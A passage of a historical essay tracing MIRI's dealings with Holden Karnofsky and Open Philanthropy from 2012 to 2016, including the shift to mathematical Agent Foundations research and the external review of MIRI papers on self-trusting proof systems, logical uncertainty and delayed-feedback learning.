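Karnofsky, who had no training in AI, was telling a group of self-taught specialists that their theory was probably irrelevant and possibly dangerous. Yudkowsky's reply was largely about expertise. He denied that he was arguing from authority or that only experts should take part, but he insisted that comparing the safety of AI designs takes skills that take years to build, and that people without them do not know what they are missing. He reminded Karnofsky that some donors likewise dismiss the expertise of charity evaluators because they think choosing a charity needs no special knowledge.

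The comparison is only partly fair, because a donor who doubts GiveWell can look at the trials and cost figures it relies on, while someone who doubted that Yudkowsky was an expert in Friendly AI had little similar evidence to look at. Muehlhauser could promise papers, but few had appeared.

Some readers found the arguments hard to judge. One compared himself to an ordinary voter at a political debate, whose opinion shifted with each plausible point because he could not evaluate any of them. Another said that if the question needed technical understanding, people like him could go only by style and by what sounded sensible. Karnofsky's critique did well by those standards, and several members of the institute's own community praised its clarity and good will. One of them proposed a more demanding test, in which the institute would state its claim about tools and agents as a theorem, prove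 it and submit the proof to mathematicians and computer scientists.

Another reader drew a cruder test from the admissions about management. Running a charity is a field with real experts and basic handbooks, and the institute had ignored them for years. The reader asked how likely it was that the institute had also skipped the basics of AI when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

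## How a critic came to fund work on AI risk, 2013 to mid-2016

Seven months after Karnofsky's critique, the Singularity Institute announced that it would spend a much larger share of its money on research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that its community of supporters had grown large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. The institute had just sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two. It became MIRI in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had warned they might feel awkward working for a group with a narrow or "partisan" name, so it chose one as general as a university laboratory's. The Center for Applied Rationality took over the rationality training.

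These changes answered Karnofsky's complaint about the staff's lack of focus, but not his doubts about the theory itself.

### The turn to mathematics

Muehlhauser later gave several reasons for the change, recorded in the transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from Open Philanthropy. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, while other groups were now doing the community-building. Mathematics attracted more intelligent people than essays on strategy, and academics paid more attention to it. He also expected that only people trying to design a Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build than an unfriendly one.

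According to MIRI (2013), one result had already come out of a week-long workshop in November 2012, where Yudkowsky worked with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They wanted a formal system that could reason about its own beliefs, as a machine that rewrites its own code would have to. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then be possible to write a sentence that asserts its own falsehood.

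The workshop replaced truth with probability. In its system, if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the statement that it lies between them has probability 1. Take a sentence G that means "the probability of G is below one half". If G's probability were below one half, the system would give that fact probability 1, and since that fact is what G states, G would have probability 1. If G's probability were above one half, the same reasoning would give G probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so G's probability must be exactly one half, and the system cannot determine which side of one half it falls on. The system can describe its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

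### The Agent Foundations agenda

In late 2014 MIRI research fellows Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the open problems in a technical agenda. MIRI later called it the Agent Foundations agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff called most of it "highly reliable agent design". The problems concern how an ideal reasoning machine should work, before the question of how to build one efficiently.

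Textbook theories usually treat the reasoner as separate from the world, the flaw Yudkowsky had pointed out in AIXI. A real machine is part of the world and far smaller than what it has to model. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theories of how such a machine should form beliefs and how it should choose actions. To compare two actions, a machine has to work out what would happen if it took each one, but a computer program with fixed inputs will take only one of them. Working out what would follow from the other means reasoning from a false mathematical statement about the program's output, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood.

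Another problem was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has worked out every logical consequence of what it knows, but a real computer has not. The trillionth digit of a mathematical constant is fixed, but a machine that has not calculated it has to treat it as uncertain, and nobody had a satisfactory rule for what probabilities it should assign.

The agenda also covered machines that build better machines. A machine cannot predict everything a cleverer successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor. It might try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks the simplest version of this, because a consistent formal system of reasonable strength cannot prove that its own proofs are always reliable. A machine that relied on such proofs could therefore approve only successors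 that used weaker systems than its own. The remaining problems were how to design a machine that does not resist when its operators try to correct it or switch it off, and how a machine might learn what people value.

MIRI compared this kind of work with the early theory of computer chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfectly if it had time to search every possible sequence of moves. No computer will ever have that much time, but programmers then knew what they were approximating, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. MIRI's researchers thought nobody could yet write down an equivalent program for acting well in the real world, even with unlimited computing power. They argued that without one, engineers will not know why a system works, and so will not know when it is about to fail.

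The analogy is a reasonable defence of doing theory early, but it doesn't show that the machines people eventually build will resemble the ideal reasoner closely enough for the theory to apply.

### The strategy meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky called a meeting with MIRI on 27 October 2013 and brought two critics of its approach: Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. Karnofsky began by admitting that the three of them often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy, though he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. He wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or publish results for others, whether work on its technical problems would be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people.

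Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing a set of theorems to a project that was about to build a dangerous machine. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning, though they need not work at MIRI. Steinhardt doubted this. He thought researchers could add safety later if they had done enough technical work on it, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

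Amodei described an object-recognition system of the kind Google might build within 10 or 20 years, which would rely on statistical learning and whose inner workings nobody could follow. He asked whether a Friendly AI could safely include such a system. Yudkowsky was mostly happy with this as long as the learned part only supplied information. He became nervous when a learned part chose actions, and most of all when it could change the AI's own code, because a single error there might permanently distort the AI's purpose.

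They disagreed more deeply about testing. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees only for what they literally cover. He argued that if someone draws a thousand balls from a well-mixed barrel, the next one will probably look like the others, but that ten thousand good results in simulation don't give the same assurance about a machine acting in the real world with new powers, because the conditions have changed.

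They also disagreed about who could do the research. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it was enough to describe a problem in plain English, because academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve a problem at least halfway before it could pass it on. Karnofsky believed academics would produce plenty of good research if someone interested them in the subject, and that better tools would make the hardest problems easier later. The participants agreed on little except a summary of their differences, which MIRI (2014) published.

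Since then, developers have built the most capable AI systems with statistical learning, which supports Steinhardt's view on the choice of methods. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how easily people could inspect such systems, which the summary also covered. Steinhardt and Amodei had expected little difficulty in examining the internal state of a question-answering machine. By 2016 Karnofsky himself thought the leading methods made this extremely hard.

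In January 2014, Steinhardt also told Muehlhauser that he thought cultural distance and poor communication separated MIRI from other researchers more than differences in reasoning did. He would have started from the harm that badly engineered software already does and the growing reliance on autonomous systems (MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines but said that some people were not excited by the approach.

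### Existential risk, January 2014

On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again, this time to explain his views on existential risk. He preferred the term "global catastrophic risks", meaning anything that could do unprecedented damage to the whole world. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he drew a curve of human living standards that was flat for most of history and then rose sharply. Because nobody fully understood the rise, he thought any disaster large enough to interrupt it might end it permanently. He therefore saw little point in separating the disasters that would kill everyone from those that would not.

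Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of ending humanity's prospects is ninety times worse than one with a 1 per cent chance. He also expected the future to depend on some break with present trends, such as a machine that improves itself, while Karnofsky mostly expected those trends to continue. Karnofsky thought people had been bad at predicting where history was going but good at simply doing useful things.

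They disagreed less about funding. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he started funding work on risks such as bioterrorism and AI, and Karnofsky answered that it was less than Good Ventures had. He already guessed that too few people were funding such work. He objected to people citing Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* to show that existential risk must come first, without asking whether anybody was already dealing with the risk. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed with this objection. In the summary MIRI published as *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), the participants thought their whole disagreement might come down to how AI would develop.

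Karnofsky later named this meeting as one that changed his view of MIRI's staff. He had found that they offered positive reasons for thinking the important scenarios had a chance of at least 1 per cent, or 10 per cent, rather than relying on tiny probabilities.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

That same month his staff began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, a brief survey to see whether the cause deserved more work. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, said the question that had mattered most to him was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. In 2012 he had assumed that important subjects have experts, and that the experts on this one had strong arguments against MIRI but were not bothering to make them. He suspected that the distinction between tools and agents was one of those arguments.

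He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject or afraid of looking foolish, and did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. By June 2014 he guessed that researchers were neglecting a problem that might need attention.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, that of giving a machine goals that match what people value. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools. He gave the fullest account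 of these events in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long companion to the essay.

His staff paused their investigation to wait for a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a new and mostly volunteer organisation, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Reports from it convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. More than 8,600 people eventually signed the open letter that followed, but its wording was so broad that he did not count it as an endorsement of Bostrom. In March Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. During 2015 he also came to expect powerful AI sooner, and in 2016 he called the cause an outstanding philanthropic opportunity.

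His new explanation was that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise". He said the risks mixed technical and social questions, were not relevant to any recognisable current problem, and did not belong to any branch of computer science. He did not know of anyone who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

This is a good reason to stop treating AI researchers' silence as evidence against the problem. Karnofsky's evidence was partly second-hand, from friends describing their colleagues, but his own prediction about Bostrom's book had also failed, and he took that seriously. The new explanation made it harder to evaluate MIRI, however. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that a consensus of people who ought to know better than he did could change his mind. If no such people existed, he could not ask them about MIRI either, and those who had thought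 longest about the subject included the people asking for funding.

### What he kept from 2012

Karnofsky stopped drawing conclusions from the experts' silence and lost most of his confidence in tool AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, now seemed to him a quicker way to build an agent than a tool. He did not abandon tool AI, but said he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He also stopped thinking that good ideas nearly always come from trial, error and competition. He had read about the history of science and philanthropy and found more successes of pure reasoning than he expected, including Jeremy Bentham's views on slavery and women's rights.

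He still rejected arguments that relied on tiny probabilities, and still thought that supporters of AI safety gave too little weight to feedback and that donors with little time could sensibly prefer GiveWell's top charities. He wrote that MIRI had improved its operations and dealt with some of his criticisms, especially its lack of focus.

He did not use either essay to retract his estimate that a carefully checked Friendly AI would still be more than 90 per cent likely to end in catastrophe. He had plainly given up his forecast that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to look unimportant, since he now called value alignment a real risk. But he had not announced any change in his view of MIRI's mathematics.

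### The Future of Life Institute's competition

Open Philanthropy's first large grant in the field went to a competition for research funding run by the Future of Life Institute. After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it planned to distribute about $6 million of that through the competition. Nearly 300 applicants sent proposals. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round proposals with Amodei's help and concluded that the institute would have to reject good ones without more money. They attended the final panel meeting in June and gave enough to fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

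The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 winning teams, 16 reviewers and $7.1 million in awards. MIRI won $299,310, of which Fallenstein received $250,000 over three years for work on the technical agenda and Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on how AI may develop. Only three project grants were larger than Fallenstein's, and they went to researchers at Berkeley, Padua and Stanford. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) lists two other winning projects on which MIRI researchers were to collaborate, one at Oxford on how a program can learn people's preferences from their often irrational behaviour and one at Cambridge on self-reference in software that checks proofs.

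The competition's panel compared MIRI's proposals with those of university laboratories and approved particular pieces of work. Nobody had to decide whether MIRI as a whole deserved support, as Open Philanthropy would have to do for a direct grant. The award gave MIRI the kind of credential it had lacked in 2011.

The Future of Life Institute's grant competition was not fully independent. Tallinn, a MIRI donor, had co-founded the institute and paid for its Puerto Rico conference. Amodei sat on the review panel. According to a later review by Open Philanthropy, he pressed for 11 proposals to reach the second round, of which 10 did and four won grants. About eight of the 37 winners were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether its money paid for MIRI's awards.

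According to the same review, the results were fairly satisfactory, with six of the eight going fairly well and two making less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried that some academics would describe their usual research as safety work to win a grant. They had also found in 2015 that several strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the grants were small, and that few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the method behind most recent progress.

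### People on both sides

By August 2015 Muehlhauser had left MIRI and was a research analyst at GiveWell. Soares had succeeded him as MIRI's executive director that year. In August GiveWell disclosed that Soares shared a house with two of its analysts, Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman. It also disclosed that Beckstead, by then on its staff, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the competition and later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Steinhardt and Christiano, who would both advise Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers in 2016, won grants of $88,050 and $50,000 in the competition.

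In his 2016 account, Karnofsky, who shared a house with Beckstead, said he thought his changing social circle had influenced him, but only in a relatively minor way. He said he saw most of the people involved through work.

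## The 2016 review of MIRI's papers: who was asked and what they found

Open Philanthropy needed to know whether MIRI's research was good before deciding on a direct grant, so in 2016 it asked specialists to read MIRI's recent papers. Beckstead led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the work of evaluating the research.

### Reviewers and questions

MIRI put forward five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would add. It also did not want Christiano, an adviser who had worked with MIRI in earlier years, to judge his own collaborations.

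Three of the five results were finished papers. One was about a logic that can check proofs about its own proofs, and two were about logical uncertainty. The other two, also on logical uncertainty, were an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy and the work on logical induction, which nobody had yet written up.

Each of the four papers had two reviewers from among Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. By its count, one of them reviewed the paper on self-checking proofs, because people with the right background were hard to find, and two reviewed each of the other three papers. That makes seven external reviews from eight reviewers. No external reviewer saw the logical induction result, which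 MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. MIRI presented it to Dewey and Christiano, who reviewed it.

Beckstead asked the two groups different questions. The external reviewers judged whether the arguments were sound, how new the results were and how hard it would be for someone else to reach them. They also judged how much the results added to the understanding of reasoning "under deductive limitations", meaning reasoning by someone who has not had time to work out everything that follows from what they know. They did not have to consider AI risk. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much AI safety would benefit from more work of the same kind.

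Professors assessed the mathematics and four advisers judged whether it mattered, which was a sensible way to divide the work. But two of those advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had argued against MIRI's approach at the 2013 strategy meeting, and a third, Christiano, had helped produce one of MIRI's early results.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might lead to safer AI, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. He, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

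Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, without names. It includes all five external reviews of the finished papers but only four of the advisers' six, because one adviser did not give permission. Soares (2016) answered the published reviews in 24 numbered replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

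### A logic that checks its own proofs

Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but may replace its own code. Before it installs a new version, it should have a proof that the new version won't overwrite the file either. The new version will later replace itself too, so the proof has to cover whatever the new version will accept as a proof. Löb's theorem rules out the simplest solution, a logic that can prove all its own proofs are sound.

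In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, found a way round this for higher-order logic (HOL). This widely used logic is the basis of several proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked in one copy of the logic, outer HOL, and used it to describe a second copy, inner HOL. Kumar and others had already proved that any formula provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it, where a model is a collection of objects that obeys the logic's rules. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model whose objects match those of outer HOL, and wrote a program that takes a formula and produces a proof that it means the same thing inside the model as outside. So if inner HOL proves the formula, it is true in the model and therefore true outside.

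Gödel showed that no such logic can prove its own consistency, so this needs an extra assumption. The model needs a set big enough to hold a copy of almost everything in HOL. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had earlier shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory, and the two now derived that model of set theory from a simpler axiom. The axiom amounts to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building new ones. Set theorists often study this assumption.

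With one inaccessible cardinal, the method works only once, because inner HOL cannot use the same assumption to justify another copy of itself. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed n of them, each nested in the next. The largest supplies the model, which still contains the smaller ones. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 inaccessible cardinals, it can trust anything inner HOL proves from n. An operating system that starts with three could approve a successor whose proofs rely on two, and that successor could approve one whose proofs rely on one. The chain ends at a version that assumes none and can approve no successor in this way.

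The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such a tower, to any chosen depth, in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, since it takes both programming skill and a command of metamathematics, the study of formal systems. One of those 20 could probably finish the programming in well under a year of full-time work, though the time needed for the design would be harder to predict. Specialists already knew the underlying principle, that a system can safely check its own proofs only in layers, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals in this way in 2010 for another proof assistant, Coq. The reviewer credited Fallenstein and Kumar with seeing the connection to self-updating software and building the first working machinery.

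The reviewer's main reservation was that the paper did not test the method on a self-updating program, so the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to foresee. The paper also did not include a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need, and the reviewer warned that non-experts could easily miss this. Soares agreed with both points. Kumar was leading a follow-up project funded by the Future of Life Institute, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. Soares added that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers, but wanted to encourage people who verify software to develop tools that can handle programs that change themselves.

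Both published reviews by the advisers praised the work but doubted its relevance. One adviser called it "a meaningful step forward" but expected future AI to reason with probabilities. The adviser thought such a machine could judge its own reliability from experience, as people do, and would probably never run into the logical obstacle. This adviser still rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, including the proposals sent to the Future of Life Institute.

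The other adviser considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual. They expected AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb and use logic when it was useful. They also mentioned Karnofsky's old suggestion that developers might build tools instead of agents. Even if machines did end up proving theorems about everything, the adviser thought this would happen so much later that the problem was less urgent. They saw easier ways around the problem, such as giving a machine a fixed number of layers of trust in itself, or letting it improve one component at a time.

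Soares answered that MIRI had tried improving one component at a time and found that it did not help. A fixed number of layers would avoid the difficulty without explaining it, and MIRI was using the difficulty as a clue to what was missing from existing theories of reasoning. This reply is slightly awkward because the chain in Fallenstein and Kumar's paper is also finite for any given n. He gave a better answer about heuristics, which was that a heuristic probably won't work if the thing it approximates wouldn't.

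Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed mainly about two other questions. He thought it was harder than they believed to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier to influence, through basic research, what kind of AI people build first. Reviewing a paper about HOL could not have settled either question. The advisers have been closer to the truth on the second so far, because the leading AI systems learn from data and MIRI's research on logic did not change that.

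### Probabilities for unproved statements

We can reasonably put the chance that digit number 10^100 of pi is a 7 at 1 in 10. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so mathematicians' usual axioms either prove or refute the claim that it is a 7. The standard rules for the probabilities of logical statements, known as coherence, give every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0. A reasoner who obeys these rules must therefore already know the digit, as if they had had unlimited time to think.

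In 2012 Abram Demski designed a program that revises its probabilities round after round and arrives at coherent ones in the limit. Until the program finds a proof of a statement, however, it may give the statement any probability, and then switch to 1. If the statement describes what a long computation will produce, the probability may become sensible only after the program has run the computation. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), which Demski wrote with Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others, looked for rules that a reasoner could follow sooner.

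M(n, φ) is the probability that the program gives a statement φ in round n. The new definition sets three conditions on it. The probability of a contradiction must tend to 0 as n grows. For any list of statements φ(1), φ(2), ... in which each provably implies the next, M(n, φ(n)) must converge. For any three lists where, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, the sum of the probabilities given to those statements in round n must approach 1. The last two conditions cover all lists that a program can write out in time that grows no faster than some power of n.

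Most of the result follows from the condition on three lists. Suppose one list contains only theorems and the other two contain only a contradiction. Exactly one of the three statements in each round is then true, so the sum of their probabilities must approach 1. The probabilities of the contradictions approach 0, so the probability of the theorem must approach 1. The program therefore has to learn the pattern even if the proof of the nth theorem is far too long for it to find by round n.

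The same argument extends to any fixed number of lists, and so to the digits of pi. Suppose there are ten lists, where the nth statement on the first is that digit number 10^n of pi is a 0, the nth statement on the second is that it is a 1, and so on up to 9. Exactly one of the ten is true for each n, so their probabilities must approach a total of 1 long before anyone could calculate the digits. Probabilities of 0.1 each would satisfy this, but so would 0.91 for the 7 and 0.01 for each of the others. In their conclusion, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no reason to expect their method to arrive at 10 per cent in such cases.

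They also designed a program that meets the conditions. In round n it runs about 2^n random programs for 2^n steps each and reads their outputs as claims about which statements are true. It goes through the programs in order and accepts each one's claims unless it finds a conflict with those it has already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims.

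To look for conflicts, the program searches every proof up to a length of 2^n. If proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, there are 2^(2^n) of that length alone, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. Both external reviewers objected to such running times, and the first reviewer thought any method meeting the definition would probably be as slow.

The first reviewer, who disclosed working on the related problem of making good decisions with limited computing power, did not find the results particularly interesting. They saw no reason why the probabilities used by real decision-makers should meet these conditions, such as the one about statements that each imply the next. They also asked what someone who needs an answer soon should do. That person would have to stop at a small n, and the theory does not show how far M(n, φ) would then be from its final value. The reviewer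 suspected that no program could work this out in general. They were also unsure whether the final probability meant anything useful for a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

This reviewer had looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers and had much the same reaction. They called the authors "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", and warned that this judgement should be taken with a huge grain of salt. They were nevertheless "quite enthusiastic" about the general area. Soares did not dispute the description. He said that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, hoping that some deep problems were easy but awkward for everyone else.

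The second reviewer was also "not extremely impressed", though they called the importance of the results largely a matter of opinion. They wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. They had also listed the 1 in 10 probability for a digit of pi among the paper's aims, though the authors had said they could not promise it.

Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one example. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, includes infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat each of these as an independent guess, so the chance that all of them are true is zero, as is the chance that a biased coin lands heads forever. A reasoner using such a method cannot even suppose that the rules of arithmetic hold. In MIRI's method, a single random program can assert all the axioms together,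 so the chance is greater than zero. On running time, Soares replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning cannot run on a computer. He considered a doubly exponential method progress because it was at least computable.

The adviser whose review of this paper Open Philanthropy published found it better written than most papers they read, but thought it had little to do with safety. They argued that a machine that misses a pattern can be safe if its uncertainty is appropriate, but an inductively coherent machine may assign certainty to something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself after more computation. The adviser preferred to study systems that work, such as AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo gives each position a probability of winning, and those probabilities should be consistent. If one move leads to a winning position, the position before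 the move is also a winning one. The adviser's example of good research in this area was double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning method that systematically overestimates future rewards. They rated the paper somewhere between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", and added that they might very well have misjudged it.

The adviser's objection applies to the definition itself, so a faster program would not answer it. A limit does not depend on any finite number of rounds, so a program could give absurd probabilities for its first trillion rounds and still be inductively coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues had found a similar fault in Demski's guarantee, and their conditions reduce the fault but do not remove it. Soares said that MIRI was not aiming at perfection and used simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the theory of good reasoning. He thought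 the machine-learning community would do research like double Q-learning anyway, so MIRI could contribute more elsewhere.

He also conceded that neither this paper nor its companion on delayed feedback was especially compelling on its own, although he had counted the two as a single result when MIRI put them forward. He found it interesting that the simple method for respecting logical relationships conflicted with the simple method for learning from frequencies, and that work on combining them had led to *Logical Induction* (2016).

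### Predictions whose answers come too late

The companion paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), treated learning from frequencies as a problem of prediction with delayed feedback. For example, after seeing many digits of pi, a reasoner should consider a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI.

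In their model, a learner predicts the results of larger and larger computations and sees each result only after the computation finishes, so the delays keep growing. The learner can consult a collection of forecasters, some good and some bad. In the usual theory, it aims to do almost as well as the forecaster who turns out best in hindsight. The difference between its total error and that forecaster's is called regret, and a good learner's average regret per prediction shrinks to zero.

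The paper first showed that this is impossible if delays can grow without limit. The first external reviewer thought this result trivial and gave a quick argument. If the result of step n arrives eⁿ steps later, where e is about 2.718, then by step T the learner has seen only about log T results. That is 13 results after a million steps and 27 after a trillion. Nearly all the evidence is missing, so the learner cannot tell which forecaster to follow. The reviewer added that nobody had published the observation before.

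Garrabrant and his co-authors used a longer example, which also shows why the standard remedies fail. Someone tosses a fair coin and asks for one prediction of how it landed before showing it, then tosses another and asks for ten predictions of that coin, then a third with a hundred, and so on. The best forecast is always 50 per cent. If error is measured as the square of the distance from the truth, that forecast has an error of 0.25 every time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 for heads and 1 for tails. About nine tenths of all the predictions so far concern the latest coin, so if it lands heads, the gambler's average error is at most about 0.1, and the sensible forecaster looks much worse. A second gambler, who always predicts tails, does equally well when it lands tails. A learner that follows whoever has the best record will keep switching between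 gamblers.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sequence of predictions in which each was made after the previous one's result was known. In the coin example, this means one prediction per coin. The gambler's average penalty is now 0.5 and the sensible forecaster's is 0.25, so the gambler soon falls permanently behind. EvOp scores each forecaster based on its worst comparison with any of the others and copies the one with the best score. The main theorem is that if some forecaster in the collection is Bayes-optimal, meaning it always makes the best possible prediction from the available evidence, then EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's.

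Convergence can be extremely slow. In the reviewer's example with exponential delays, EvOp could make its first three comparisons at steps 1, 4 and 59. The result of the prediction at step 59 arrives exp(59) steps later, so the fourth comparison would come after about 4 × 10^25 steps. The authors proved some bounds on the time EvOp needs, but wrote that calling them "weak" would be an understatement.

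The first external reviewer also found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depended. The lemma states that the score of a Bayes-optimal forecaster stays within some limit, so that EvOp never abandons it for good. Any advantage a rival gains over such a forecaster is luck, and the proof has to show that this luck cannot accumulate too far. For each comparison, it therefore tracks the information available to the learner when the forecasters made their predictions and after the result came in.

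The reviewer raised three problems. First, the definition of what the learner knew depended on the eventual number of comparisons, which depends on the future. If the definition includes information about the future, the rival's expected gain may no longer be zero, but the proof required it to be zero. Second, the proof used an inequality for a random number of comparisons, though the inequality holds for a fixed number. The reviewer suggested first proving it for every fixed number. Third, the paper included no proof of its claim that the sequence was a Markov chain, one in which the next state depends only on the present one. A second lemma had the same faults. The reviewer concluded that the result was not established, but suspected that someone could repair it "with considerable effort".

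Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor published a note of clarifications, confirming that the quantities in question depend only on what the learner has seen so far and that the sequence is a Markov chain, and the authors revised the paper. The revised proof records the time of each comparison together with the observations up to that time, which addresses the worry about the future. It also applies the inequality to each possible number of comparisons and adds up the probabilities, much as the reviewer had suggested. The sum stays small because the scoring rule's requirement for a rival gets slightly stricter with each extra comparison, so each probability is smaller than the last by a constant factor. The reviews contain no response to the revised proof.

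The two external reviewers disagreed widely about how hard the work was. The first thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor with the right knowledge could reproduce the results in "a couple of weeks", but would need a month or two to write a formally correct argument. The second wrote that any competent graduate student "with mathematical maturity" could derive the main results "in a day or two", because the algorithm only has to finish in a finite time. This estimate probably undervalues the paper, since under the theorem the algorithm's predictions also converge to the best ones, and the proof of that part had gone wrong.

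They also disagreed about novelty. The second reviewer knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The first listed several and said that the authors had overlooked one by Quanrud and Khashabi. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* proves that standard methods have a regret of at most about the square root of D, the sum of all the delays. With no delays this gives the usual result, the square root of the number of steps. The bound is useful when delays grow moderately, but when they grow exponentially it exceeds the worst possible regret and so guarantees nothing. Earlier work had therefore covered more than the second reviewer realised, but not MIRI's extreme case.

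The second reviewer raised another doubt about the coin example. They believed that the sensible forecaster's regret does vanish on average, because every gambler does worse than 50 per cent on average. This is true if one first picks a gambler and then averages over all the ways the coins might land. The revised paper instead picks the gambler who did best for each way the coins might land, and then takes the average. One of the two gamblers is always far ahead after the latest coin, so on this definition the regret never vanishes. Soares did not discuss the point and said that he agreed with almost the whole review.

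Soares did defend the paper against the first reviewer, who had asked why it did not use the simplest method, the exponentially weighted average, in which forecasters lose influence as their errors add up. He replied that the coin example existed to show that this method fails. The method ends up predicting heads with near certainty whenever a coin lands heads, and tails with near certainty whenever it lands tails. Discounting old errors does not help either, because someone can always design an example with longer runs.

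The reviewer had also complained that a learner facing several kinds of computation would need some information about which kind came next. Soares explained that MIRI had in mind a stranger setting, in which every possible computer program runs side by side and each result is announced as it comes in, for example that machine 37 has just stopped with output 1. The learner has to discover which parts of this stream are predictable. He accepted that this was very difficult and said it was why the paper made such strong assumptions.

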